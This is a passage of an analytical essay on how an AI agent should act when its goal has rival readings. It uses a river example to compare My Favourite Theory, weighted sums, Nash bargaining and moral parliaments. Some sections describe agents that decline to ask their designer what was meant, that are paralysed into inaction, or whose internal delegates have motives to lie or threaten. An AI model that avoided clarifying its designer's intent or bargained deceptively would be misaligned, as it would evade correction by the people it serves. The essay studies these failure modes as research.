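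Both panels voted 4–2 for the same rule, which ranked patients by prognosis, broke ties with a weighted lottery and never took a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But three of the four characters who sat on both panels changed their votes. In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that reallocating ventilators would save six to nine more patients. In the second, the same character also considered the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and trauma among staff, and opposed reallocation.

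Zohny may be right to attribute the shifts to the new members, but each panel met only once, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Either way, a reading's delegate should keep the same values throughout the debate, and these characters didn't. If the fish reading's delegate can be persuaded to care about lawsuits, its vote no longer shows what the fish reading recommends. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found a related effect even without rival viewpoints. When identical models discussed moral dilemmas as a group, their joint verdicts were more utilitarian than their individual ones. A parliament of such models could lean towards one theory for reasons unrelated to the agent's credences.

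Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, do not use a vote. Their system gives each agent a demographic identity and an ethical framework, has the agents debate a public policy, and reports any remaining disagreement as one of its results. They describe it as support for human decision-makers, not a decision procedure. An agent that has to act by itself would still need a rule for handling the disagreement.

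The closest thing to a test of vote trading took place in a Stanford class, which its teachers describe in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Thirty students each trained an agent to represent them, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Before any trading, the agents matched their students' votes on ten shareholder proposals 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Each agent then received a hundred tokens to buy and sell votes on three divisive proposals, and the software enforced every deal.

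Most of the trading made little sense. Agents often paid others who were already voting their way. One agent did sell its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. A parliament depends on this kind of exchange, though the teachers say this one could have been a fluke. They suspect that the tokens meant nothing to the agents, and note that almost none of the agents knew how much their students cared about one issue compared with another. A delegate for one of the river agent's readings would at least have that information, because the reading's utility function contains it.

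## The case for one reading, or for asking what was meant

A weighted sum needs a common unit, a bargain needs a disagreement point and a parliament needs rules of procedure. An agent needs none of these if it follows the reading it thinks is most likely to be right. It can also try to find out what its designer meant, and if it succeeds, it no longer has to combine readings.

### Following the favourite

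Writers on moral uncertainty call the first policy My Favourite Theory. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on the subject, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. De Blanc's procedure does something similar for goals, since it keeps only the best-scoring map.

The policy is easy to apply. If the river agent has 51% credence in the clarity reading, it runs the filter, whether it counts fish singly or in hundreds. Adding the option of a dam that nobody would build does not change the agent's choice, and the agent needs no negotiation between readings.

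The usual complaint is that the policy ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes someone with slightly more than half their credence in one theory and the rest in another. Going up scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while going down scores 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should go up, which risks three units on the second theory to gain one on the first. Gustafsson answers that the complaint compares a difference on one theory with a difference on another, and that moral theories typically don't provide an exchange rate. Without one, nobody can say that the stakes are higher on the second theory.

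This defence is weaker for readings of a single goal, because the river's records suggest a rate of ten fish to one point of clarity. At that rate, reeds are worth 6 on both readings, while the filter is worth 10 on the clarity reading and −4 on the other. With 51% credence in clarity, the filter has an expected value of about 3.1. An agent that runs it anyway gives up nearly half the value of the reeds, so a defender of the policy has to explain what is wrong with the rate.

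Gustafsson and Torpman's full version, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, also covers ties. When the most credible theory ranks the options equally, the agent follows the next most credible one. When several theories tie for most credible, the agent may not follow one that it has violated more recently than the others. This stops a person who is evenly split on abortion from sabotaging a clinic on Wednesday and then punishing himself for it on Thursday. It also makes a river agent with equal credence in both readings keep following whichever it follows first. If the agent runs the filter this month, it violates the fish reading, so next month it must still follow the clarity reading and refuse to stock. The river gains 10 points and loses 40 fish, when filtering and then stocking would have gained 6 points and 60 fish.

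### Ten variants against one

A more serious difficulty is how to count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. This person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9%. Egoism is now the favourite, and the person must follow it even when all ten varieties forbid what it recommends.

Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. If the ten varieties differ only on choices the agent is certain never to face, they count as a single theory with 90% credence.

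MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She doesn't know exactly how much extra weight to give people who are worse off, so she divides the 98% evenly among 98 versions of prioritarianism. They all agree about her current choice, but they would disagree in a few rare cases. The rule therefore counts them separately, at 1% each, and Tracy has to follow utilitarianism.

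Gustafsson still thinks the objection fails. People who find Tracy's instructions absurd may believe that she should do whatever is most likely to be right. That is a different policy, called My Favourite Option, and it can lead an agent in circles, much as majority voting can. Or they may believe that the 98 versions belong together. If so, there must be some principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. (MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on the first idea, which their own theory also rejects.)

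The reply is logically sound, but the agent still has to find the grouping. The river agent needs one because its records fit every blend *w* × clarity + (1 − *w*) × fish/10. If it spreads its credence evenly over all values of *w* between 0 and 1, each blend gets a negligible share.

Suppose first that the agent is certain it will only ever choose among doing nothing, the filter, stocking and reeds. On each blend, reeds score 6, the filter scores 14*w* − 4 and stocking scores 10 − 14*w*. The filter is best when *w* is above 5/7, stocking is best when it is below 2/7, and reeds are best in between. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule sorts the blends into these three groups. The middle group has 3/7 of the credence and the others have 2/7 each, so the agent plants reeds.

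But grouping the blends by what they recommend turns My Favourite Theory into My Favourite Option. The circles do not arise here, for the same reason that a parliament of blends cannot vote in a circle. The groups also depend on the agent being certain which choices it will face. If it might face other trade-offs between clarity and fish, almost any two blends could disagree about one of them. Every blend then counts separately, so the agent has no favourite.

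### Copies in a bargain

Some bargains have a counting problem too. Suppose that reeds will not grow, the dam is not an option and the disagreement point is doing nothing. If the agent runs the filter with probability *q* and otherwise stocks fish, the expected gains are 14*q* − 4 points of clarity and 100 − 140*q* fish. Nash's rule without weights maximises

(14*q* − 4) × (100 − 140*q*)

The maximum is at a *q* of 1/2, which gives 3 points and 30 fish. If the agent lists the fish reading twice, perhaps because two of its translations turned out to be the same function under different names, the second bracket is squared. The best *q* then falls to 3/7, and the expected result becomes 2 points and 40 fish. With ten copies, it would be about 0.5 points and 55 fish, although nothing about the river or the evidence has changed.

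The exponents that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use remove this effect, as long as the copies share one credence. With 1/2 for clarity and 1/4 for each copy of the fish reading, the best *q* is 1/2 again. But if the agent gives equal credence to every entry on its list, each exponent is 1/3 and *q* goes back to 3/7. (The moral marketplace theory uses the product without weights, so copies can affect how the parties divide the gains from a contract, even though they bring no extra resources.)

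A weighted sum has the same weakness. If two copies of one reading and the clarity reading each get a third of the credence, the copies together count for twice as much as the clarity reading. Credence therefore has to depend on something other than the number of entries.

### Where credences could come from

Fit with the past can eliminate bad translations, but it cannot rank rival readings that fit equally well. Simplicity might rank them. An agent could start by halving a reading's credence for each extra bit needed to write it down. The clarity reading mentions one quantity, while a blend mentions two and a weight, so the blend would start with less credence. This would also let the agent consider an unlimited number of readings, because the long ones would get very little credence.

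However, a reading's length depends on the language the agent writes it in. That language is the new model, which the agent adopted because it predicts rivers well. If the model has a variable for suspended particles but describes fish only as patterns of cells, the clarity reading will be shorter for reasons unrelated to the designer. Simplicity can also favour dangerous readings. A fish reading that rises forever is shorter than one that levels off after the first thousand fish, but the one that rises forever lets the fish farm dominate a weighted sum.

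Evidence about the designer is more relevant. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated goal itself as such evidence. It describes a designer who has a true reward function in mind and writes down a substitute, called a proxy, that should produce good behaviour in the environment the designer is planning for. Given the proxy, that environment and a list of possible true rewards, a robot can infer a probability for each possible reward. It can then plan to avoid states where its estimates of reward vary widely. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumptions behind this inference. The designer picks from a known set of proxies and gets approximately optimal behaviour in the original environment, and the robot starts with a prior over the true rewards.

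In the river's old environment, a designer who wanted either clear water or fish would have got equally good results from a goal that mentioned clarity, fish or health. The wording is therefore no evidence of which one the designer wanted, and the robot's credences stay at their prior values. The method does show that the goal is uncertain wherever clear water and fish no longer go together. A robot that avoids uncertain rewards would then plant reeds, which score the same on both readings on the records' scale.

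To break the tie, the agent needs a different kind of fact. Suppose it learns that an angling club paid for the work, and judges this nine times as probable if "healthy" meant full of fish as if it meant clear. Its credence in the fish reading rises from 50% to 90%. My Favourite Theory, the weighted sum on the records' scale and the parliament then all select stocking fish. A weighted Nash bargain with doing nothing as the disagreement point gives stocking a 39% chance and the reeds 61%. Because the first three methods now agree, the agent no longer has to choose among them.

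### Uncertain meaning and conflicting values

If two neighbours disagree about the river because one likes to swim and the other likes to fish, each loses something when the other gets their way. Learning more about either of them doesn't resolve the conflict. But if one designer wrote the goal and meant clear water, the agent has no conflict to settle. The fish reading was a mistake, and forty dead fish are no loss by the standard the agent was supposed to follow.

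This difference affects how well arguments about moral uncertainty carry over. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that moral uncertainty should be treated like ordinary uncertainty. They point out that ordinary gambles usually have a shared scale, such as dollars in a casino or points in a football game, while moral theories often lack one. They don't think this rules out weighted sums, and it is an even weaker objection to adding up readings that can take their scale from a shared past.

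But there may be no fact about what was meant. The designer may never have imagined a river with clear water and few fish. If asked about one today, she might make up her mind on the spot, and she would then be settling the goal rather than reporting what she had meant. Or several designers may have agreed on the word "healthy" because each understood it differently. In that case, the readings do represent conflicting values, and a compromise between the designers may be more appropriate than a search for the right reading. The agent can also give some credence to this possibility.

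### Whether to ask

Suppose the river agent considers the two readings equally likely and has reeds available. It can plant them now, or it can first open a letter in which the designer says which reading she meant. If it opens the letter, it will run the filter or stock fish, depending on which she meant.

On the reading that turns out to be true, the agent gets 10 by opening the letter and 6 by planting reeds, with fish counted in tens. The letter is therefore worth up to 4 points of clarity or 40 fish. But suppose that the agent asks its delegates for permission first. Their answer depends on what they think they represent:

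| | Clarity delegate expects | Fish delegate expects |
|---|---|---|
| Plant reeds now | 6 points | 60 fish |
| Open the letter, counting both possible answers | 3 points | 30 fish |
| Open the letter, counting only the case where the delegate's own reading is the one meant | 10 points | 100 fish |

Delegates who care only about their own function count the outcomes under both answers. The fish delegate sees an even chance of gaining 100 fish or losing 40, an average gain of 30, which is worse than the 60 from the reeds. The clarity delegate makes the same calculation with 10 and −4, and both refuse to open the letter. The agent then never learns what its goal meant, although it could find out without using any resources.

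Delegates who consider only the case where their own reading is right both agree to open it. The fish delegate ignores the loss of 40 fish, because the agent would run the filter only if the designer had meant clear water, and then the number of fish would not matter. In symbols, the first kind of delegate maximises the expected value of *u*ᵢ, and the second kind maximises the expected value of *u*ᵢ given that reading *i* was meant. In decisions without an inquiry, maximising either expected value usually leads to the same choice, because what the agent does is independent of which reading is true, so the earlier examples work with either kind of delegate.

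A weighted sum can make the same mistake. If the agent adds the unconditional values, opening the letter scores 3 + 3 = 6 and planting reeds scores 6 + 6 = 12, so it leaves the letter closed. The correct sum uses each reading's value if that reading is true, which gives 20 for the letter and 12 for the reeds. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information in this way. In one of their examples, the head of a foundation can spend $10 million on a malaria charity and buy 100,000 years of healthy life, or spend it on getting hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the second option is worth nothing, but has 1% credence that it is worth as much as 3.8 million years of healthy life. On current evidence, she should choose the malaria charity. Learning the truth would change her choice only in the 1% case, where it would gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth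 37,000 years on average, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price.

Michael Plant raises a related question about bargaining in an article for the Happier Lives Institute. He imagines a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that studying more philosophy would bring both to 50%. Each theory has a sub-agent who is certain of it and controls resources in proportion to the philanthropist's credence. The sub-agent whose share would grow favours studying, and the other opposes it. (Plant's text reverses the two.) He wonders how bargaining could account for the value of moral information when every sub-agent is already certain, and suggests adding some undecided ones.

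Part of the difficulty comes from the numbers. A philanthropist who expects to end up at 50% on average should already be at 50%, because a consistent reasoner doesn't expect evidence to move their credence in a known direction. A sub-agent who is certain of a theory should also expect honest study to support it. Both sub-agents would then favour studying, like the second kind of delegate in the river example.

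An agent that follows My Favourite Theory may not want to ask either. With 90% credence in clarity, it can run the filter and gain 10 points by its favourite reading's standard. If it opens the letter first, it has a 10% chance of having to stock fish and lose 4 points, so the expected gain drops to 8.6 and it leaves the letter closed. If it counts only the case where its favourite is right, it gets 10 points either way. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties, it then uses the fish reading to break the tie and opens the letter, but it would not do so if that meant losing even a tenth of a point of clarity.

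### Letters that may be wrong

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory himself, and his reason also has to do with learning. Suppose that the river agent will receive the letter whether or not it asks, but that the letter comes from a forgetful colleague of the designer and names the right reading only 60% of the time. Credences start equal, so the letter raises one reading to 60%, and My Favourite Theory follows that one. If the designer meant clarity, the expected result is

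0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 4.4 points

If she meant fish, the plan's expected result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−40) = 44 fish. The agent could have ignored the letter and planted reeds, for 6 points on one reading or 60 fish on the other. It can work this out before the letter arrives, so it knowingly follows a plan that is worse in expectation on both readings.

Gustafsson makes this argument with moral theories, using scores of 5, 4 and 1 as in the case about stakes. He finds it decisive because it compares the plans within each theory and needs no exchange rate between theories. He also argues that the same problem affects My Favourite Option, variance normalisation and other approaches that avoid comparing theories directly. A weighted sum in fixed units avoids the problem. An agent using such a sum on the records' scale plants reeds until its credence in one reading passes 5/7 (about 71%),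 so it would act on the letter only if the colleague were right more often than that.

The blends make even a reliable answer less valuable. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over all the values of *w*, learning the exact value is worth about 1.1 points on average, compared with 4 when there are only two readings. In three cases out of seven the agent would plant reeds anyway, and in the others it usually gains less than 4 by switching. It can make this choice without the exact value, by asking the designer whether she would prefer the filter to the reeds and whether she would prefer stocking to the reeds.

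### Weights that follow predictions

Delegates who each assume their own reading is right disagree about the facts, since each expects the letter to name their own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a machine should serve parties whose beliefs and goals both differ. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with an example about a cake.

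Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting it gives each 20. They would both prefer the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

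A robot that adds their utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. It will give Alice the whole cake only if her utility has at least 2/3 of the weight, because 30 times her weight must be at least the 20 that splitting gives. It will give Bob the whole cake only if her utility has at most 1/3. The robot therefore has to change the weights once it sees the colour. Critch proved that any Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to his becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

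The designer's letter works like the colour of the cake. The clarity delegate gives the answer "clarity" a probability of 1 and the fish delegate gives it 0, so all the weight moves to the reading the designer names. The calculation is the same as updating a credence by Bayes' rule, but the weights mean something different. Bob still wants cake after he loses a bet because the cake is red. When the designer answers "clarity", the fish reading has turned out to be false, and the agent has no reason to regret giving up the fish.

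Observations of the river itself would not change the ratio of the two weights. Both readings use the same new model, so both delegates expect the same water levels, fish counts and effects from the filter. The agent therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, whatever it observes. Critch and Russell show that their result reduces to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi when the parties share the same beliefs. In that theorem, the weights are fixed from the start.

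Rewarding good predictions could even be a mistake. Suppose the two readings came with slightly different models, and the fish reading's model was better at forecasting floods. Critch's rule would give the fish reading more weight after every flood. That is fair between parties who agreed to such a bet, but floods are not evidence of what the designer meant by "healthy".

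## Whether combining readings avoids paralysis

The river is hardest for the agent when reeds will not grow and nobody can build a dam. The agent can then filter the water, which adds 10 points of clarity but loses 40 fish, or stock fish, which adds 100 fish but lowers clarity by 4 points. Under the consent rule it does neither. A weighted sum, a bargain or a parliament is worth the trouble only if it improves on doing nothing.

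### Mixtures and the veto

A bargain that starts from doing nothing leads the agent to act, but only by mixing the two jobs, as with the coin toss that gives 3 points and 30 fish on average. The agent can also divide the season between the jobs, if half a season of each has half the effect. Any mixture with between 2/7 and 5/7 filtering is at least as good as doing nothing on both readings.

If the agent must choose once and may not mix actions, bargaining leads it to do nothing, as the consent rule did. This holds even if bargaining starts from each reading's worst available outcome, a loss of 4 clarity points and 40 fish. Compared with that, doing nothing gains 4 points and 40 fish, for a product of 160. The filter is the worst action for fish and stocking is the worst for clarity, so each gains nothing on one reading and has a product of zero.

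So the mixtures overcome the veto, and multiplying the gains only selects one of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow mixtures from the outset, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* calls them crucial to the benefits of maximising a product.

An agent that maximises a normalised sum does not need to mix options in order to act. Under range normalisation, with the equal credences left out, the filter and stocking each score 0.43 and doing nothing scores 0. Every mixture of the two jobs also scores 0.43, so the agent has no reason to toss a coin rather than pick one. Either pick sides with one reading, and with 51% credence in clarity the agent chooses the filter every time.

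The difference grows if the choice comes up every month and the effects add up. Filtering for a year gains 120 points and loses 480 fish, while alternating gains 36 points and 360 fish. At the records' rate of ten fish to a point, both plans are worth 72 points, so a sum on that scale ranks them equally. Summing avoids inaction but doesn't protect either reading from a large loss. A parliament with 51 clarity delegates also filters every month if it votes separately each month, because the agent follows the larger bloc.

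### When doing nothing is the best deal

Now suppose the side effects are worse. The filter still adds 10 points of clarity but kills 120 fish, and stocking still adds 100 fish but lowers clarity by 12 points. An even mixture loses 1 point and 10 fish. Clarity improves only if filtering is more than 6/11 of the mixture, and fish numbers rise only if it is less than 5/11. Every mixture therefore leaves at least one reading worse off than doing nothing, and mixtures with between 5/11 and 6/11 filtering leave both worse off.

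With equal credences, the normalised sum and bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback both choose inaction. So does a parliament, if doing nothing is on the ballot, because its delegates expect a lottery that is bad for both sides. This inaction is efficient, because no available action or mixture of actions would be better for one reading without being worse for the other. In the milder case, inaction wasted a gain that both readings could have shared, and only that kind of inaction is clearly a failure of the decision rule.

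Some mixture of the filter and stocking helps both readings exactly when the filter's gain in clarity times stocking's gain in fish exceeds the product of the two losses. In the milder case, the gains multiply to 10 × 100 = 1,000 and the losses to 4 × 40 = 160, so doing nothing is wasteful. In the harsher case, the gains still multiply to 1,000 but the losses multiply to 12 × 120 = 1,440, so doing nothing is efficient. The test requires no exchange rate between clarity and fish, since counting fish in hundreds divides both products by 100.

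Mixtures also become less useful as the number of readings grows. Suppose a different action is best on each of *m* readings, and each action gains *g* on its own reading and loses *l* on every other. An even mixture gains on every reading only if *g* is greater than (*m* − 1) × *l*, and if the even mixture fails, so does every other. With fish counted in tens, the milder river has a *g* of 10 and an *l* of 4. With three readings of this kind, an even mixture would still gain on all of them, but with four, doing nothing would be efficient again.

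The schemes give different results once the credences are unequal. In the harsher case, summing on the records' scale favors filtering when credence in clarity passes 6/11, or about 55%. Bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback leads to no action at any credence short of certainty, because every mixture is still worse than doing nothing under one reading.

That makes the bargain vulnerable to a reading on which inaction is best. Suppose the agent has a tiny credence that a "healthy" river is one that nobody interferes with. On this reading, doing nothing scores 0 and any action scores −1, so its negotiator has nothing to gain from a deal and rejects everything, including reeds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position, and here a credence of one in a million is enough to stop the agent permanently. Inaction counts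 as efficient because it scores highest on one reading, but the agent is still paralysed in practice.

Under the other methods, such a reading's credence limits its influence. In the milder case, with the remaining credence split equally among the other readings, summing range-normalised scores favours acting unless the hands-off reading has more than about 18% credence. A weighted bargain that starts from each reading's worst outcome makes the chance of doing nothing 7/3 times the hands-off reading's credence, so 1% credence gives a 2.3% chance of doing nothing.

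When theories vote without making deals, the one with the most credence can again decide every outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* tested this with trained agents in a trolley problem where the agent could push a large man, redirect the trolley with a switch, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing, but deontology rated the switch as less bad than the push, which made the switch a possible compromise. Under Nash voting, which is named after Nash's work on equilibrium and involves no bargaining, the agents either pushed or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence, apart from minor artefacts. A rule based on variance normalisation chose the switch when the credences were similar, and chose it more often as the stakes rose. Nash voting also reached compromises when the theories trained against an unknown adversary,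 but the training was somewhat unstable.

Even where inaction is efficient, the agent has a reason to keep asking what its designer meant. In the harsher case, staying idle gains it nothing, while a reliable answer would let it gain 10 points or 100 fish, depending on which standard is right. With reeds available, the same answer was worth only 4 points or 40 fish.

### Where the bargaining starts

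How much a bargain can protect each reading depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there is no fact about what this outcome would be for moral theories, since the bargaining is only a metaphor, so they suggest choosing whichever point gives a satisfactory theory. Lloyd resists this suggestion. His approach gives each theory property, so there is a fact about what happens without a deal.

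*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which uses the Nash product as a formal model of contractualism, doesn't regard the disagreement point as a significant assumption. It argues that the point is "a sort of null action", so assigning utilities to it is much like assigning them to any other action. Assigning the utilities may well be easy, but the river agent first has to decide which outcome counts as the disagreement point, and that decision can change what it does.

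Besides doing nothing, one candidate is the worst outcome on each reading, and a variant takes the worst among efficient options only. Another is the random dictator, a lottery in which the chance of choosing the action a reading ranks highest equals the agent's credence in that reading. With divided resources, as in the moral marketplace theory, the agent splits the budget among the readings and spends each share according to that reading. The table shows the results for the river with the milder side effects. Its last column adds a dose of chlorine, which would raise clarity by 11 points and kill 1,000 fish.

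| Disagreement point | Filter and stocking only, 80% credence in clarity | Reeds and dam added, equal credences | Chlorine added as well, equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 63% chance of the filter | Reeds | Reeds |
| Worst available outcome | 80% chance of the filter | Filter | Filter |
| Worst efficient outcome | 80% chance of the filter | Reeds | Filter |
| Random dictator | 80% chance of the filter | Reeds | Filter |
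| Divided resources | 80% of the budget on the filter | Reeds | Filter |

The first column follows from two results that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for choices between two options. If the disagreement point combines each theory's worst outcome, the weighted Nash solution is the same as the random dictator, so the chance of choosing the filter equals the credence in the clarity reading. This gives an expected 7.2 points and −12 fish. The fish reading does worse than if the agent had done nothing, which this bargain allows.

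For other disagreement points, they lengthen or shorten the straight line through the two options until it contains exactly the points that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. They then divide this line in proportion to the credences, and the solution is the available mixture closest to the dividing point. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the line runs from 2/7 to 5/7 filtering. A credence of 80% in clarity puts the dividing point four fifths of the way along it, at about 63% filtering. The expected result is 4.8 points and 12 fish, so both readings gain.

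The second column shows the damage that a dominated option can do. The dam lowers the worst outcome to −4 points and −1,000 fish, and measured from that point the filter beats the reeds, as it did in the earlier calculation. A dam that kills more than 190 fish is enough to make the agent mix some filtering into the reeds, and from 390 the agent only filters. If the agent considers only efficient options, the worst outcome is −4 points and −40 fish. The reeds then have a product of 10 × 100 = 1,000, while the filter and stocking score zero.

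Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend this exclusion, using an example about grants. Abdullah has four applications and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans:

| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

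Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so they should not affect the choice among the other three options. But they do if the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory and the credences are equal. With the experiments included, cash transfers score 60 × 10 = 600 and beat the disease project, which scores 65 × 9 = 585. Without them, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, so cash transfers score zero and the disease project wins with 5 × 9 = 45.

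Chlorine gets around the exclusion because it is the best action for clarity and is therefore efficient. It lowers the worst efficient outcome for fish to −1,000. It also changes the random dictator, since the clarity reading now has a more destructive favourite. The expected result without a deal becomes 3.5 points and −450 fish, and the filter looks good to a fish negotiator by comparison. The agent then runs the filter although reeds are available, and the fish reading has lost ground only because the other reading wanted something more extreme. (This also gives negotiators a motive to make threats.)

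Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the random dictator is also not well defined when one theory ranks two options joint first and another theory ranks one of those two above the other. If a second filter cleared the water equally well but killed 400 fish, the two filters would tie on the clarity reading, and the fish reading's position without a deal would depend on how the agent broke the tie.

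Dividing resources makes an idle agent unlikely, because the agent can spend each reading's share without the others' agreement. Rethink Priorities compared several methods by giving imaginary delegates nine charitable projects to fund, in a parliament modelled loosely on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI projects. Nash bargaining, which started from budget shares proportional to credence, behaved much like simple division, and these two methods spread the money most widely. This is to be expected if each worldview strongly favours one project, since few deals would then improve on spending its own share.

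But giving each reading a share of the budget can also be wasteful. In the harsher river case, spending half the budget on each job causes a net loss of 1 point and 10 fish. Although each negotiator could spend their half immediately, their best contract is to leave the river alone, much as the two representatives in the Procreation case do better by buying bed nets.

### An agent that is already at work

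An agent will probably discover that its goal is ambiguous while already pursuing it. Suppose the river agent has been running the filter for years when it learns from its new model how the filter affects fish. "Doing nothing" could mean switching the filter off or leaving it on.

If it means switching off, the agent bargains as before and plants reeds where it can. If it means leaving the filter on, the clarity negotiator already has the best available outcome and will refuse any change, including the change to reeds. Credence doesn't affect this refusal, so the agent keeps filtering even with 99% credence in the fish reading. If it had been stocking fish when it adopted the new model, it would keep stocking them for the same reason. Two agents with the same readings, credences and river could therefore behave in opposite ways because they were doing different things when they adopted the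 model.

A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero point doesn't change how it ranks the actions. For a bargain, "off" is often the more natural choice, but switching off can do harm. Stopping a pump halfway through a flood could be worse on every reading than any action the agent is considering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention starting from whichever option is best on non-moral grounds, which doesn't depend on the readings' scores. A translated goal has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps what would happen if the agent handed the river back to the people responsible for it.

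### When an improbable reading decides

A deteriorating river creates a different danger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an exact condition for a bargain to follow an improbable theory completely. Let theory 1 have most of the credence and prefer option *a*₁, and let theory 2 prefer *a*₂. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the only options apart from mixtures of them, the weighted Nash solution is *a*₂ for certain when

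p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction is small when, according to theory 1, a breakdown would lose far more than accepting *a*₂ would. The second is close to 1 when, according to theory 2, a breakdown is only slightly worse than *a*₁. If both conditions hold, a little credence in theory 2 is enough.

Suppose the river will silt up unless the agent acts, which would cost 200 points of clarity and 50 fish compared with today. Either job would prevent this, and each would still have its milder effects compared with today. The agent has 90% credence in clarity. Relative to letting the river silt up, the two actions now gain:

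| Action | Clarity gained | Fish gained |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the water | 210 | 10 |
| Stock fish | 196 | 150 |

The right-hand side of the condition is (14/196) × (150/140), or about 0.077. The ratio of the credences is larger, at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, so the agent stocks fish even though it is 90% sure that it should filter. It would stock fish even if its credence in the fish reading were only a little over 7%.

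Summing on the records' scale would favour running the filter, by 8.6 to −2.6. Bargaining from the worst efficient outcome would give the filter a 90% chance of running. When there are only two options and the disagreement point assigns each theory the value of its worse option, bargaining can never make the improbable theory's preferred option certain. That option gives the other theory no gain over the disagreement point, so the first denominator in the condition is zero.

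The candidates therefore protect against different things. Doing nothing protects the agent against the dam and the chlorine, but it lets a reading with 10% credence determine what happens to the silting river. The worst efficient outcome handles the silting river well but fails when someone offers chlorine. An agent could switch between them, but it would need another rule for when to switch, and nobody has proposed one that covers all these cases.

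### Fair before the toss

Tossing a coin between filtering and stocking improves the expected outcome on both readings, but either result is worse on one reading than doing nothing. Filtering kills 40 fish, and stocking lowers the water's clarity by 4 points. The consent rule would have prevented either loss, but the agent gives up that protection when it accepts the lottery.

If one designer wrote the goal and meant one of the readings, the toss is reasonably easy to defend. Its outcome doesn't depend on what she meant, so by her own standard she can expect to gain 3 points if she meant clarity and 30 fish if she meant fish. Assuming the reading is right about risk, she would prefer the toss to an idle agent in either case. If the readings stand for two designers with conflicting values, one of them will lose and may find little comfort in knowing that the odds were fair. Newberry and Ord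 concede that their voting lottery may also look less appealing after the draw than before it.

Taking the action that the lottery would most probably select, instead of drawing at random, would break the bargain, just as counting the votes did in the river parliament. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest doing this in one version of their theory. With 80% credence in clarity and doing nothing as the disagreement point, the fish negotiator agreed to an expected gain of 12 fish. An agent that takes the more probable action filters every time, so the negotiator always loses 40 fish instead.

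Repeating the choice works better. If the agent tosses a fair coin each month for a year and the effects add up, the chance that the year's result is worse than inaction under at least one reading is about 15%, whereas a single toss makes this certain. Alternating between the jobs removes the risk, because six months of each add 36 points and 360 fish. This requires the agent to keep to the schedule after a month that favours one reading, and a fish must count the same in June as in December under the fish reading.

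Alternation fails when a single turn does permanent damage. If one month of filtering killed the last members of a native species, later stocking could restore the number of fish but not the species. Under a fish reading based only on the number of fish, this loss would not matter, and the agent would keep alternating.

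## Tactical behaviour by readings

Tactics such as lying or making threats are possible only when something acts on a reading's behalf. A utility function alone is just a list of numbers. The agent might simulate delegates, for example by having language models play them. It might train a separate policy for each reading and let the policies compete for control. Or its decision rule might calculate what perfectly strategic parties would do, without any part of the agent playing them. One game-theoretic model of this last kind has two parties take turns making offers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the model's outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the parties become more patient.

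An agent that feeds the true functions into a formula avoids the problem of false reports, but the formula can still favour a reading because of the shape of its function. In an example from the same paper, two parties divide a pie. The first values a share *x* at *x*. The second values the remainder at √(1 − *x*), so its first slices matter most. The product of the two values, *x*√(1 − *x*), is largest when *x* is 2/3, which leaves the second party a third of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could get, leaves the second party 38%.

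Both parties in this example are honest, but the second has a reason to lie, because Nash's rule would give it half if it claimed to value every slice equally. The river agent's records don't show whether the benefit of extra fish levels off, so whoever writes the fish reading can strengthen or weaken its bargaining position by modelling that benefit as a straight line or a curve.

### Lying about the dam

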